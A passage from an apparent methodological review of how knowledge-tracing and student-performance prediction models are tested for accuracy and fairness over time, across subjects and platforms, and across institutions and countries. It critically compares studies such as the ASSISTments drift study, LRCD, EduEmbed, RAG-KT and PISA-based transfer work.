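Item-level SAKT starts 0.079 ahead of BKT but loses 0.039 more than BKT each year, so BKT overtakes it after about two years (0.079/0.039). A random split within one year would have shown SAKT clearly ahead, but by the fourth year BKT leads by almost 0.08.

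How soon BKT outperforms item-level SAKT depends on the measure. On log loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened, SAKT falls behind after about 1.7 years. On the F1 score, which is based on predictions of right or wrong answers rather than rankings, BKT is ahead from the start.

### Other explanations for the decline

BKT's score of 0.842 is unusually high. On the same platform, *Knowledge Tracing Over Time* (Lee, Croteau and colleagues, 2023) reported AUCs of only about 0.67 to 0.77 for BKT. BKT also beats DKT by 0.10, which is odd because Zhang and colleagues found BKT behind DKT at every practice opportunity. The SAKT scores are high too, compared with the 0.68 to 0.69 that Padi and colleagues obtained on older ASSISTments data without tuning. Part of the difference may come from how the studies prepared their data. *Knowledge Tracing Over Time*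 counted each attempt as a row and had 49% to 55% correct answers, against 66% to 73% in the five-year study. Leakage could also raise scores this much, so anyone reusing the models should check for it first.

The paper's figures for BKT's loss don't fully agree either. The text gives about 0.03 in one place and at least 0.05 for every model in another, and the fitted line gives 0.04. The discrepancy has little effect on the comparison with item-level SAKT, because the crossing falls between 1.9 and 2.2 years with any of these values.

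A bigger problem is that the students and their assignments changed as the models aged. The number of students fell from 437,500 in 2020–21 to 50,896 in 2023–24, and the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 66% over the five years. The average assignment shrank from about 11 rows to 6. KT models predict better when they have more history, so shorter assignments could lower the AUC even if students learned as before. The four-year result also comes from only one pair of years, with models from the first pandemic year tested on 2023–24.

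Testing models trained on older and newer data on the same test set shows how much of a drop in performance comes from an outdated model rather than harder test data. *Knowledge Tracing Over Time* made this comparison with data from before and after the start of the pandemic in March 2020. Standard BKT trained on the earlier data had an AUC of 0.732 on data from that period and 0.727 on the later data, a drop of 0.005. BKT trained on the later data reached 0.749 on the later data, so using the older model lowered AUC by 0.022. The drop of 0.005 understated this loss because the later data were easier to predict. In the five-year study, harder data may have exaggerated the loss instead.

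Lee and colleagues suggest that SAKT declines faster because of its attention mechanism. Attention can pick up patterns that span months of work, and these may stop holding when the curriculum or the order of skills changes. They doubt that model size is the cause, since SAKT with skill labels has about a third as many parameters as DKT but lost more AUC. The attention explanation is still a conjecture, and SAKT also had more room to fall because it started with a much higher AUC than DKT. SAKT with skill labels lost 30% of its AUC above chance (0.5) in four years, and DKT lost 32%.

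Unfamiliar questions are a simpler explanation for the drop in item-level SAKT's performance. The filter counted assignments across all five years, so a problem set could pass even if teachers used it often in 2023–24 and never in 2019–20. An older model would then have no information about that set's questions. This would fit the pattern Lee and Heffernan describe, in which the drop was sharpest in the first year and then slowed to about the same rate as the skill-label version's.

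### Whether fairness drifts too

A model that was about equally accurate for all groups in its first year may not stay that way. *When the Past != The Future* (Deho, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that unfairness in learning-analytics models rose in proportion to drift in the data, and that drift in the inputs mattered more than drift in the outcome. *Is It Still Fair?* (Deho et al., 2025) compared algorithms designed to make models fair and also found that drift could seriously worsen fairness. Unlike the earlier paper, it found no correlation between the size and direction of the drift and those of the resulting unfairness. A tester therefore can't infer from a small change in the inputs that a model is still fair.

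The type of drift may matter more than the amount. Yao and colleagues studied 1.3 million first-year students at 23 US community colleges, predicting who would return the next autumn. They always tested on 2021 entrants, whom they divided into four groups by gender and under-represented racial minority status. The largest AUC gap between any two groups was wider where concept drift differed more between groups. A difference of 0.1 in their drift score was associated with a gap about 0.056 wider. Differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect.

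Their simulation shows how this can happen when only one group's relationship between inputs and outcome changes. Adding old data pulled the model towards the stable group, raising its AUC for that group and lowering it for the other. The evidence from the colleges is weaker, because small groups give noisy estimates of both drift and AUC, and noise alone can make the two appear related. No group did consistently worse across the colleges, so a tester can't know in advance which group to watch.

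In a tutoring system, the tutor's decisions can also widen a gap over time. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, simulated 10,000 learners in two groups with the same starting ability. The automatic grader marked correct answers as wrong more often for one group, by 5 percentage points, a difference they had measured in the worst of three language models. The tutor then underestimated those learners and gave them easier exercises. In a simplified version of the model, the researchers proved that below a certain error rate the only effect is easier work, while above it the learners' progress decays. The result depends on the assumption that students learn little from exercises far from their level, and the study had no real learners. It still identifies a weakness of forward-in-time tests, because the model can appear accurate for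 both groups if the test data also contain the grader's mistakes.

### Changes in logs since students began using generative AI

There is now good evidence that generative AI has changed the data these models use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, a maths platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on a graph on screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

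They also examined ALEKS placement tests, which students take either supervised at a campus testing centre or unsupervised and remotely. In supervised tests, response times on word problems and graph problems did not diverge. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. For a question that 70% of students used to answer correctly, those changes would mean about 64% with supervision and 81% without it.

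The researchers could not observe AI use directly, and the estimate for supervised tests is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions. Programming data support the same explanation. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026) compares five semesters before ChatGPT with five after, on an unchanged graduate assignment. Final programs became longer, and students changed more code between submissions but gained fewer marks each time.

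In Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), copying from a chatbot acts like a higher guess rate, because students can answer correctly without having mastered the skill. Correct answers are then weaker evidence of mastery, but a model fitted to data from before chatbots would still use the old, lower guess rate and end practice too soon.

Testing on ordinary homework logs may not reveal that copying has distorted the model's mastery estimates, because the model predicts whether the recorded answer will be correct, and a copied answer counts as correct. The AUC could even rise while the mastery estimates get worse. Testers should therefore check predictions against at least some answers that students gave under supervision. Copying is unlikely to explain most of the decline in the ASSISTments study, because the share of correct answers fell.

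### Setting a retraining interval

How often the model is retrained should depend on how much accuracy it loses as its training data ages. The tester first decides how large a loss is acceptable, then sets aside the latest year with known outcomes as the test set. They train one copy of the model on data ending one year earlier, another on data ending two years earlier, and so on, using the same amount of data each time. The differences in AUC on the test year show the loss from each extra year, and a paired bootstrap over students gives their uncertainty. A two-semester comparison like the one on StudyChat is too short to measure this yearly loss.

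A retrained model is already a year old in this sense, because it is trained on data from last year's students. On the fitted lines from the ASSISTments study, item-level SAKT retrained every summer would have an AUC of 0.872 rather than 0.921, compared with 0.832 for BKT. In a second year without retraining, its lead would disappear. If the school accepts an AUC loss of 0.02 relative to a newly retrained model, BKT could run for three years, while item-level SAKT would need retraining every year. Lee and colleagues suggest that deeper models may do better when refitted every two to three years, but their figures indicate that this is too long for item-level SAKT. These figures only illustrate the method, since part of the measured decline may come from harder test data.

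The tester also has to choose how many past years to train on. At some of the colleges Yao and colleagues studied, adding older cohorts steadily improved predictions for 2021. At others, it made little difference, or improved predictions at first and then made them worse. Comparing models trained on different numbers of past years, all tested on the same year, will show which pattern applies.

The interval should also suit the group whose predictions deteriorate fastest. If the average AUC falls by 0.01 a year but one group's falls by 0.03, the average drop exceeds a limit of 0.02 in the third year, but that group's drop exceeds it in the first. A new curriculum, a new version of the tutor or a sudden influx of students is a reason to retest early, and monitoring can help detect less obvious changes. After each retraining, the tester should compare the groups again, because the new model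 may be less accurate for a group that the old one predicted well.

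## Testing the model on new subjects, question banks and platforms

A new subject, unlike a new cohort, brings questions and skills that are not in the training data. Most KT models can't predict answers to them because the models' parameters belong to particular questions or skills. BKT's learning, guess and slip rates for "Polynomial Factors", for example, can't be used to predict answers about photosynthesis. A neural network has an embedding for each question or skill, which is a list of perhaps 64 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. If no student in the training data answered a question, its numbers are still random.

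Copying embeddings from another subject's model doesn't help, because the embeddings of separately trained models differ in scale and meaning. In *Language Representation Favored Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Cognitive Diagnosis* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a neural model that reached an AUC of 0.82 after training on maths scored 0.50, which is chance, when its maths embeddings were random.

Researchers have tried to make models work in new settings by describing questions in words, mapping each student's state from one subject to another, and looking up similar cases from other platforms. Their papers use "generalisation" or "cold start" both for tests that hold out only learners or a few questions and for tests that hold out a whole subject or platform. A tester has to check what was held out and whether the model also received answers from the new setting.

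### Describing questions by their wording

Norris and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict "Correct" or "Incorrect" from input that includes each question's wording, answer options and concept label. During fine-tuning, they counted errors only on those two words, so the model learned to predict results rather than reproduce questions.

The researchers tested the models separately on new students and new questions. For new students, they trained on 90% of the 39,873 students on Eedi and tested on the rest. For new questions, they held out ten that covered a range of topics and difficulty, which 7,297 students had answered. They compared F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of answers predicted to be correct that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the model identified). The older models' F1 fell from 0.777 on familiar questions to 0.732 on the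 ten new ones, while the language model's stayed at 0.843.

These scores are hard to judge without a simple baseline, which the study doesn't report. Students answered 62.3% of all the questions correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would give an F1 of about 0.77. The older models scored the same on the full test. The language model's 0.85 is a real improvement, but this baseline would be different for the ten new questions, depending on how hard they were. Because there were only ten, thousands of answers give a precise average for those questions but don't show how much the result would vary with another ten.

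The new questions came from the same platform and subject, and the training data probably included other questions on the same skills. Answers to questions on new skills seem to be harder to predict. In *Beyond ID Embeddings* (2026), a model that uses question text predicted 75.6% of answers correctly on skills missing from its training data, compared with 71.0% for the better of two older models. The study's upper bound was 83.5%, so using the text closed only about a third of the gap between the older model and that bound.

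A language model without fine-tuning would avoid the problem of missing training data, but the evidence on how well such models predict student performance is mixed. In Norris and colleagues' test on Eedi, an untuned three-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.756, slightly above DKT's 0.732. In *FoundationalASSIST*, much larger untuned models did little better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.56 and was right 56.2% of the time, against 51.3% for always predicting "correct".

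### Describing questions by skill name and success rate

Many datasets don't include the questions' wording. LRCD, a method developed by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, describes a question by the name of its skill and the share of students who got it right. It describes a student by listing the questions they have answered, each described in the same way and followed by the student's result. A text-embedding model turns every description into a vector, and the student's vector is the average of the vectors for the entries in their list. Small neural networks trained on the original subject then convert these vectors into inputs for a cognitive diagnosis model. This type of model is related to KT, but it estimates mastery from a set of answers without tracking changes over time. For a new subject, LRCD keeps all the trained weights fixed and uses new descriptions.

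After training on physics and biology, LRCD reached an AUC of 0.802 on maths, compared with 0.817 for a similar model trained on maths. The gap was larger when LRCD moved from school maths to a platform of mostly university-level courses, where it reached 0.816 and a model trained locally reached 0.896. The researchers express such results as shares of the local model's AUC, which makes the losses look smaller because chance is 0.5 rather than 0. Measured from 0.5, LRCD kept 95% of the local model's advantage in the first case and 80% in the second.

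Liu and colleagues call this "zero-shot" because training used no answers from the new subject. The predictions did use them, since the student descriptions drew on 70% of each test student's answers in the new subject and the success rates came from the same records. A school launching a subject would have no such records in the first week. Once it had them, it could train a local model, which was more accurate in every comparison. LRCD would also save little time. It needs 0.1 seconds for 50,000 answers, which the researchers describe as 406 times faster than retraining, so retraining takes about 41 seconds.

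The descriptions also matter less than the method's design suggests. When the researchers replaced them with random vectors, AUC on three subject transfers fell only from 0.80–0.84 to 0.76–0.81. Random vectors contain no information about the new subject, so most of the predictive value must have come from the students' answers. The study doesn't compare the method with predictions based on each student's and each question's success rate, so it doesn't show how much the method adds to those answers.

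### When a larger language model transfers worse

*Embedding Enhancement via Fine-Tuned Language Models for Learner-Item Cognitive Modeling* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends LRCD with a method called EduEmbed. EduEmbed uses descriptions similar to LRCD's but first fine-tunes the language model on students' answers. The model produces a vector for the student, the question and each skill. Comparing the student's vector with a skill's vector gives an estimate of mastery, m, and comparing the question's vector with the skill's vector gives a difficulty, d. For a question with one skill, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(m − d))). After fine-tuning, the language model stays fixed, and a small network adapts its vectors to the diagnosis model.

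To test transfer between subjects, the researchers trained on Chinese literature, with 28,686 answers from 562 students, and tested on maths. EduEmbed reached an AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.806 for LRCD and 0.822 for EduEmbed trained on maths. The loss of 0.01 from training on a different subject is small, but here too the model had access to the test students' other maths answers.

Liu and colleagues compared versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Within maths, including on new students, predictions improved with each increase in size. Across subjects and across datasets, they improved at first and then got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models overfit details of the subject they are trained on. The three-billion-parameter Qwen model also beat Llama and BERT in most tests, but did less well in the transfer from Chinese literature to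 maths.

A result from another dataset fits this explanation. The language model had been fine-tuned on secondary-school maths, and EduEmbed did slightly better than LRCD on the two secondary-school datasets but worse on primary-school maths (0.783 against 0.792). Still, three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a general rule. Size may also not be the only cause, because the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller models but only a small added set in the larger ones.

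The paper also describes fine-tuning the language model on the maths dataset that later serves as the new subject, and mentions excluding only that dataset's test answers. If the transfer test used this fine-tuned model, maths wasn't new to it, and overfitting to maths can't easily explain why larger models did worse on maths. The 0.804 that EduEmbed reached without fine-tuning is the safer figure for transfer from Chinese literature.

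Even so, the size result is a good reason to change how developers choose a model. A developer who compared the three sizes on new students in the same subject would pick the largest, which was not the best for a new subject. To choose a model for transfer, developers need a validation subject that differs from both the training and test subjects.

### Mapping a student's state from one course to another

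A student who is new to Python may have answered hundreds of questions on Java. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Knowledge Transfer for Cross-Disciplinary Cold-Start Knowledge Tracing*, use the Java record to estimate a starting state for Python. They train a knowledge-tracing model on the Java course, take its hidden state for each student, and group students with similar states into clusters. Several small networks, called experts, each learn a way to convert a Java state into a Python state, and the student's cluster determines how much weight each expert gets. The experts learn from students who have taken both courses. Another training step keeps the converted states of students in the same cluster close together, which lets students who took only Java contribute too. The model then predicts the student's answer from the converted state and the Python question.

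The study reports 20 transfer scenarios, covering every ordered pair of five datasets. The datasets are courses in Python, Java, C, C++ and data structures, all from the PTADisc collection and with the same 29,454 students in each. These courses do differ, but much less than literature and maths do, so "cross-disciplinary" overstates the change.

Training used answers in the new course from 0.1% of the students, or about 29 people. Students answered at least 160 questions per course on average, so this is probably several thousand answers. The model's AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for the best existing KT model in each scenario. Most of the gain seems to come from having any mapping, because replacing the experts with a single network lowered AUC from Java to Python only from 0.707 to 0.694, compared with 0.618 for the best existing model.

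Deng and colleagues also set aside 20% of the students for validation and used those students' results in the new course. This group has about 5,900 students, 200 times as many as in training, and a college launching a course would not have those results. Two of the existing models have identical scores on all three measures in all four transfers from data structures, which looks like a copying error. The study also lacks a simple baseline. An obvious one would predict a student's Python results from their success rate in Java, and would need no Python answers.

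### Retrieving similar cases from other platforms

Duan, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *RAG-KT*, don't train a model on the new platform at all. They build a shared store of records from several platforms and give a language model the relevant ones for each prediction. The method works as follows:

1. An item response model estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty, and the method sorts both into low, medium and high.
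2. A text-embedding model matches each platform's skill names to a common list of 317 maths concepts. A language model decides the doubtful cases. The matches agreed with those of experts 93% to 97% of the time.
3. Questions with the same concept and difficulty form a group, whichever platform they come from, which gives 951 groups.
4. For each prediction, the method finds the two students most like the current one in their results, the concepts they have practised and their ability.
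5. The language model receives the student's record, the records of those two students and the results of others with similar ability on the same question group, and estimates the chance of a correct answer.

In one example, a student had never answered a question on greatest common factors. Students of similar ability had got 74% of the questions in that group right, but this student had recently done badly on questions of the same difficulty. The model predicted a 57% chance of a correct answer, and the student answered correctly.

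To test RAG-KT on an unseen platform, the researchers left every Eedi record out of the store. The students, questions and platform were new, but the subject was still maths. RAG-KT reached an AUC of 0.744. The older neural networks had no trained embeddings for Eedi's questions, so they inevitably scored between 0.50 and 0.51. Two language-model methods designed for new settings, which are a fairer comparison, scored 0.64 and 0.66.

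The result looks less impressive next to Norris and colleagues' figures for Eedi, where DKT trained on the platform reached 0.732 and the small untuned language model 0.756. The comparison is rough because the studies used different samples, but it suggests that question wording alone may do as well as the whole retrieval system. The paper also doesn't explain how a new Eedi question gets its difficulty level. If the level came from Eedi students' answers, the test used more information from the new platform than it appears to.

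Finding similar students seems to add little. On ASSISTments data from 2009, replacing them with random ones lowered AUC from 0.857 to 0.836, while removing all retrieved information lowered it to 0.624. These figures may be too high because of leakage. Duan and colleagues report 0.818 for DKT on this dataset, and the *pyKT* tests found 0.826 with leakage and 0.742 without it. Each prediction takes about eight seconds, which is too slow for choosing a student's next exercise but acceptable for a report to a teacher after class.

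### What each study held out

Testing whether a model works in a new subject requires leaving that subject out of the training data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Load and Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Domain Knowledge Tracing*, trained a model on maths, physics and English together and reached an AUC of 0.94 for junior high school students. Their split held out learners, so every subject in the test was also in the training data. A separate test held out 33 skills, but no whole subject.

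The table sets out the same information for the other studies.

| Study | Held out | Answers used from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Norris and colleagues, new learners | Learners | The student's own earlier answers |
| Norris and colleagues, new questions | Ten questions | The student's answers to other questions |
| Liu and colleagues, LRCD | A subject or a platform | 70% of each test student's answers |
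| Liu and colleagues, EduEmbed | A subject or a dataset, though perhaps not during fine-tuning | Most of each test student's answers |
| Deng and colleagues | Test students' history in the new course | About 29 students in training, about 5,900 in validation |
| Duan and colleagues | A platform, with its students and questions | The student's own earlier answers, and possibly question difficulties |

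None of these studies reports how much its model improves on a simple baseline, such as the student's or the question's success rate, in the new setting. The LRCD and EduEmbed papers at least include models trained on the target subject. The others mostly compare their methods with KT models that were bound to fail in the new setting, so outperforming them by a wide margin doesn't show that the new method is accurate enough to use.

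*Transferable Student Performance Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2022) has a more useful design, because it gives schools a result they can act on: how much local data a transferred model replaces. Its models use only features that exist in any course. Given experts' difficulty ratings but no student answers from a new course, they predicted performance about as accurately as BKT and PFA models trained on thousands of that course's students. When fewer than 100 students were available, fine-tuning the transferred models on their data gave better predictions than training a conventional model on the same data.

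### A test plan for a new subject

The tester should hold out a whole subject and keep its answers out of every step before the test, including fine-tuning, choosing settings and estimating question difficulty. With records from four subjects, they could train on two, choose the model and its settings on the third, and test on the fourth. Repeating this with a different subject held out each time shows whether the result depends on which subjects are used. A new question bank or platform in the same subject needs its own test, because a model may predict accurately when the wording is new but not when the skills are new.

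The results should cover each stage of a launch, with a comparison that uses the same information as the transferred model.

| Answers available in the new subject | What to compare the transferred model with |
|---|---|
| None | The student's success rate in other subjects |
| The student's own earlier answers | The student's success rate so far in the new subject |
| Answers from 10, 30, 100 and 300 other students | BKT, PFA or a logistic regression trained on the same students |

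Only the first row is a zero-example result in the usual sense. In the last row, any validation data must come from the same 10 or 300 students. A sample of ten may contain mostly strong students, so the tester should draw several samples of each size and report how much the results vary. All models must predict answers to the same test questions, since AUC also depends on the question type, as Zhang and colleagues found on ASSISTments.

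A transferred model is worth using until a small model trained on local data outperforms it. Suppose the transferred model has an AUC of 0.68 with no local data and 0.71 after fine-tuning on 100 students, while a locally trained BKT model reaches 0.66 with 100 students and 0.72 with 300. If the transferred model is still at 0.71 with 300 students, BKT is now more accurate by this measure. A platform that enrols 300 students in the first month would need the transferred model only for that month, which may not justify the cost of a large language model. A college course with 40 students a year might use it for several years.

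A tabular foundation model could serve as the local comparison where even a small model is inconvenient to train. These models are networks pretrained on many data tables, and they can predict from a new table's rows without further training. *Live Knowledge Tracing* (2026) applies them to student answers as they arrive.

The tester should also check calibration at each stage. Students in the EduEmbed study answered 62% of the Chinese literature questions correctly but 51% of the maths questions. A model that carried over the higher rate would overestimate the chance of a correct maths answer by about 11 percentage points on average. The error might not lower its AUC, but a tutor using those predictions would set exercises that are too hard. A few dozen students' answers may be enough to fix an average error of this size, so the few-example results should include a version of the model with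 only that correction.

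## Testing the model on new institutions, regions and languages

When a tutoring company offers the same questions to schools in another state, its model already has parameters for every question and skill. But the students, teachers and schools are different, so patterns the model learned in one state may not hold in the other.

### Early warnings about rural students and less developed countries

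One of the first warnings that models may not transfer to new populations came from work on affect detectors, which infer from a student's actions in a tutoring system whether the student is bored, confused or concentrating. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, trained detectors on one student population and tested them on others. Detectors trained on urban students failed for rural and suburban students, and transfer to rural students was especially poor.

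Later work found less of a problem. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) trained detectors on a year of data from 69,174 students on an online maths platform. Detectors trained on one group of students did only slightly worse on another group than detectors trained on that group. But the study grouped students by platform use and demographic features, and such groups may differ less than a rural school differs from an urban one. Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, tested whether data from earlier schools help developers build a detector for a new one. The result depended on how the developer chose new data to label and on whether the school was urban or suburban.

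*On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested the prediction of achievement across countries, so it is closer evidence on student performance than research on affect. It used the 2015 round of PISA, an international survey that tests 15-year-olds and asks about their homes, schools and attitudes. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to identify the top tenth of students in science, using 165 variables from 5,712 US students. They then applied it to 459,842 students in 65 countries.

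They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of top students the model identifies and the share of other students it correctly leaves out. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 71.6% in the US and 60.2% on average abroad, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Scores abroad ranged from 74% in Sweden to 50% in Indonesia. Accuracy correlated strongly (0.86) with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and education.

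Li and colleagues also trained a local model in each country, and the accuracy of these models had no correlation with development (−0.01), which suggests that achievement isn't simply harder to predict in poorer countries. An unsuitable cut-off can lower a model's score even if it ranks students well. For example, a model that labels almost nobody in Indonesia as a top student scores about 50%. But the decline with development also appeared in AUC, which doesn't use a cut-off. Filling in missing answers abroad with US medians probably did add to the loss. The researchers did this to imitate a school that adopts a foreign model and has no local data.

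The main cause seems to be that the same inputs relate differently to achievement in different countries, the geographical counterpart of concept drift. Li and colleagues fitted a separate regression in each of 53 countries and compared the weights. Personal aspiration and enjoyment of science strongly predicted high achievement in the US but mattered less in developing countries, where access to computers for scientific simulations mattered more. The weights for students' attitudes and interests varied most with a country's level of development, while those for facts such as grade and gender varied less.

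This is some reason to hope that knowledge tracing (KT) generalises better, since it relies on students' past answers rather than their attitudes. PISA data can't show whether it does, because they cover a single test sitting and no practice.

### Forecasting accuracy loss from the similarity between colleges

If a model loses accuracy at institutions unlike those it was trained on, a school might be able to predict the loss from public information about itself. Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025), in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling*, tested this idea with records of more than 800,000 students who entered four US research universities and 23 community colleges between 2013 and 2019. All 23 community colleges were in one south-eastern state. Community colleges offer two-year courses and enrol many low-income and minority students.

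The researchers converted each institution's records to a common format, then trained a neural network on the 2013–2018 entrants at one institution to predict whether a first-year student would enrol there again the following autumn. They tested it on the 2019 entrants at a different institution, always a community college. With 26 possible sources for each of 23 colleges, this design allows 598 pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the transferred model's AUC from that of a local model, trained on the college's own 2013–2018 entrants and tested on the same 2019 entrants. Both models predicted outcomes for a later cohort, so the difference mostly reflects the change of institution.

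To score similarity, they took 64 variables from a federal database and sorted them into six categories: school characteristics, academic programmes, demographics, completion rates, cost and financial aid. They compared each pair of institutions in each category using Gower's method, which can combine numerical variables and labels. For a numerical variable, the usual form of the method divides the difference between the two institutions by the range across all institutions, then subtracts the result from 1. For example, if 40% of students at one institution and 55% at another study part-time, and the share ranges from 10% to 85% across all institutions, the similarity is 1 − 15/75, or 0.8. A label such as "rural" scores 1 if both institutions have it and 0 if only one does. The category's score is the average over its variables.

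A regression on the six scores explained 60% of the variation in AUC loss between pairs of institutions. Models lost less AUC when the two institutions had similar school characteristics, academic programmes, demographics and completion rates.

Yao and colleagues also combined the categories into one score. They weighted each category by |β|/(1 + p), where β is its regression coefficient and p is its p-value, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. They left out cost because models lost more AUC when transferred between colleges with similar costs. The formula does little to remove unreliable categories. Since p can't exceed 1, a category with no detectable effect keeps at least half the weight its coefficient alone would give it.

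Losses were larger when the overall score was below 0.5. For each community college, the researchers also picked the model from the most similar institution. This model did better than the average of the available models at 21 of the 23 colleges, but was generally less accurate than a local model.

These results are promising, but they may overstate how much a similarity score adds. The pairs formed two clusters, with scores of 0.15 to 0.45 and 0.65 to 0.95. The lower cluster probably consists of pairs in which a research university supplied the model, because the community colleges belong to one state and resemble each other more. If so, much of the 60% may come from university models doing badly at community colleges, which a college could guess without any score. A college might also beat the average model just by avoiding university models. It would be better to test whether the score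 predicts losses among the community colleges alone.

The researchers also fitted the weights to the same pairs they used as evidence that the score works. Each college appears in dozens of pairs, so the 598 pairs hold much less information than 598 independent results would. Anyone who wants to rely on such a forecast should fit it with some colleges left out entirely, then check how well it predicts the losses at those colleges.

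Similarity was far less useful across countries. Ren and Chan (2024), in *The alignment between contextual and model generalization*, studied 48,903 students from poorer families in 30 PISA countries. They grouped the countries by region, by wealth or with a clustering algorithm. Within each group, they trained models on all but one country and measured the error in predicting science scores in the country left out. They also measured how closely that country resembled the others on 28 characteristics of students and their schools.

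If similarity helped, errors should have fallen as similarity rose, giving a strong negative correlation. The average correlations were between −0.16 and −0.26 for countries grouped by region or wealth, but positive, at 0.24, for the clustered countries. Even the strongest correlation would explain only about 7% of the variation in error.

Ren and Chan's study design may explain part of the contrast with the college study. They did not subtract the error of a local model, and any model makes larger errors when scores vary widely within a country. Their similarity measure also compares only student and school characteristics, so it can't detect differences in how these relate to achievement. For example, interest in science may predict achievement in only one of two otherwise similar countries.

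### Why similarity doesn't forecast unfairness

Yao and colleagues ran a second regression with the same six similarity scores to predict the AUC gap, which is the largest difference in AUC between any two groups of students defined by combinations of gender and under-represented racial minority status. The scores explained only 5.6% of the variation in this gap. Some relationships were also hard to interpret. For example, similar completion rates were associated with smaller losses of accuracy but larger gaps between groups.

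The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the accuracy regression predicted the change from the local model, while the fairness regression predicted the size of the gap itself. A college where the local model already has a gap of 0.15 may have a similar gap with any imported model, and similarity to the source would not explain it. AUCs for small groups also contain noise that no regression can explain. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that unfairness after transfer is random.

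A school considering another institution's model can use public data about the two institutions to anticipate a loss of accuracy, but not whether the model will become unfair. A high similarity score can justify a trial, but the school still has to compare the model's results across groups using its own students' outcomes. Yao and colleagues also tried remedies, including separate cut-offs for different groups, but these require a college's past outcomes too.

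### Transfer between four universities

The earlier *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion about accuracy. It predicted the same outcome at four US public universities, which could not share student data and so exchanged only trained models. Agreeing on a common format for the records took a year. The training data came from before autumn 2019 and the test data from that term.

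The main models were logistic regressions, which did best overall. Gardner and colleagues applied each university's model at the other three. They also averaged the three outside models' predicted probabilities, which a university with no past records of its own could do. The table gives the change in AUC compared with the local model. Asterisks mark statistically significant losses.

| University where tested | Share of students returning | Model from A | Model from B | Model from C | Model from D | Average of the other three | Standard error |
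|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | – | −0.019 | −0.015 | −0.057* | −0.022 | about 0.02 |
| B | 57% | −0.022 | – | +0.004 | −0.041 | +0.025 | about 0.06 |
| C | 94% | −0.094* | −0.079* | – | −0.043 | −0.050 | about 0.03 |
| D | 98% | −0.039 | +0.019 | +0.013 | – | +0.003 | about 0.07 |

Three of the 12 direct transfers performed significantly worse than the local model, but none of the four averages did. Gardner and colleagues conclude that averaging performs about as well as a local model at all four universities.

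The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. University B had only about 1,000 students in its training data, and only 2% of students at D left, so both tests included either few students who left or few who stayed. With a standard error of 0.065, the 95% interval extends about 0.13 either way, so the test could easily miss a real loss of 0.10. At C, the estimate for the average is a loss of 0.05, with an interval from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.01. This result does not show that averaging is good enough for a university that could not accept a loss of 0.05. Averaging is still sensible for a university that has several outside models and no way to tell which is best, because it avoids relying on the worst one alone, such as the model from A, which lost 0.094 at C.

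The differences in return rates also make poor calibration likely, and AUC doesn't detect poor calibration. A model trained at D, where 98% of students come back, could greatly overestimate the chance that B's students will return. An adviser at B who contacted only students with a predicted chance below 50% might then contact almost nobody. Averaging the probabilities from the models trained at A, C and D would not remove this error, because all three have much higher return rates than B.

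Gardner and colleagues describe an early-warning model that Jayaprakash and colleagues (2014) built at a liberal arts college. The model identified 85% of the students at risk there and between 61% and 84% at four partner institutions.

On fairness, Gardner and colleagues found no significant difference between the AUC gaps of transferred and local models. The gaps were large with both.

| University where tested | AUC gap of the local model | AUC gaps of the three transferred models |
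|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.33 to 0.49 |

The size of the gap seems to depend more on where the model is used than on where it comes from, which could help explain why similarity to the source predicted gaps so poorly at the community colleges. But the pattern could also be due to sampling. All the models at a university made predictions for the same test students, so an unusual sample would affect every gap in that university's row. The standard errors at B and D are about 0.1 or more, large enough for sampling to have had this effect.

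"No worse than the local model" is also a low standard when the local model has a gap of 0.3. A school that adopts a model from elsewhere should check the size of that model's gap, as well as how it differs from the local model's.

### A reading model in two school districts

In *Generalizing Predictive Models of Reading Ability in Adaptive Mathematics Software*, Almoubayyed, Fancsali and Ritter (2023) transferred a model between school districts using data from MATHia, a maths tutoring program with around half a million users in the US. The model predicts whether a student will pass the state's English test at the end of the year. The software could use this prediction to offer reading support to students who struggle with the wording of maths problems.

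The inputs come from MATHia's introductory lesson, which has 36 steps and teaches students how to use the software. In one step, students must name an animal beginning with "e", but the software rejects the obvious answer, so nearly everyone has to ask for a hint. For each step, the researchers recorded whether the student was correct, the hints, the feedback on common mistakes and the attempts. They trained a small neural network on each of these four measures and combined the predictions.

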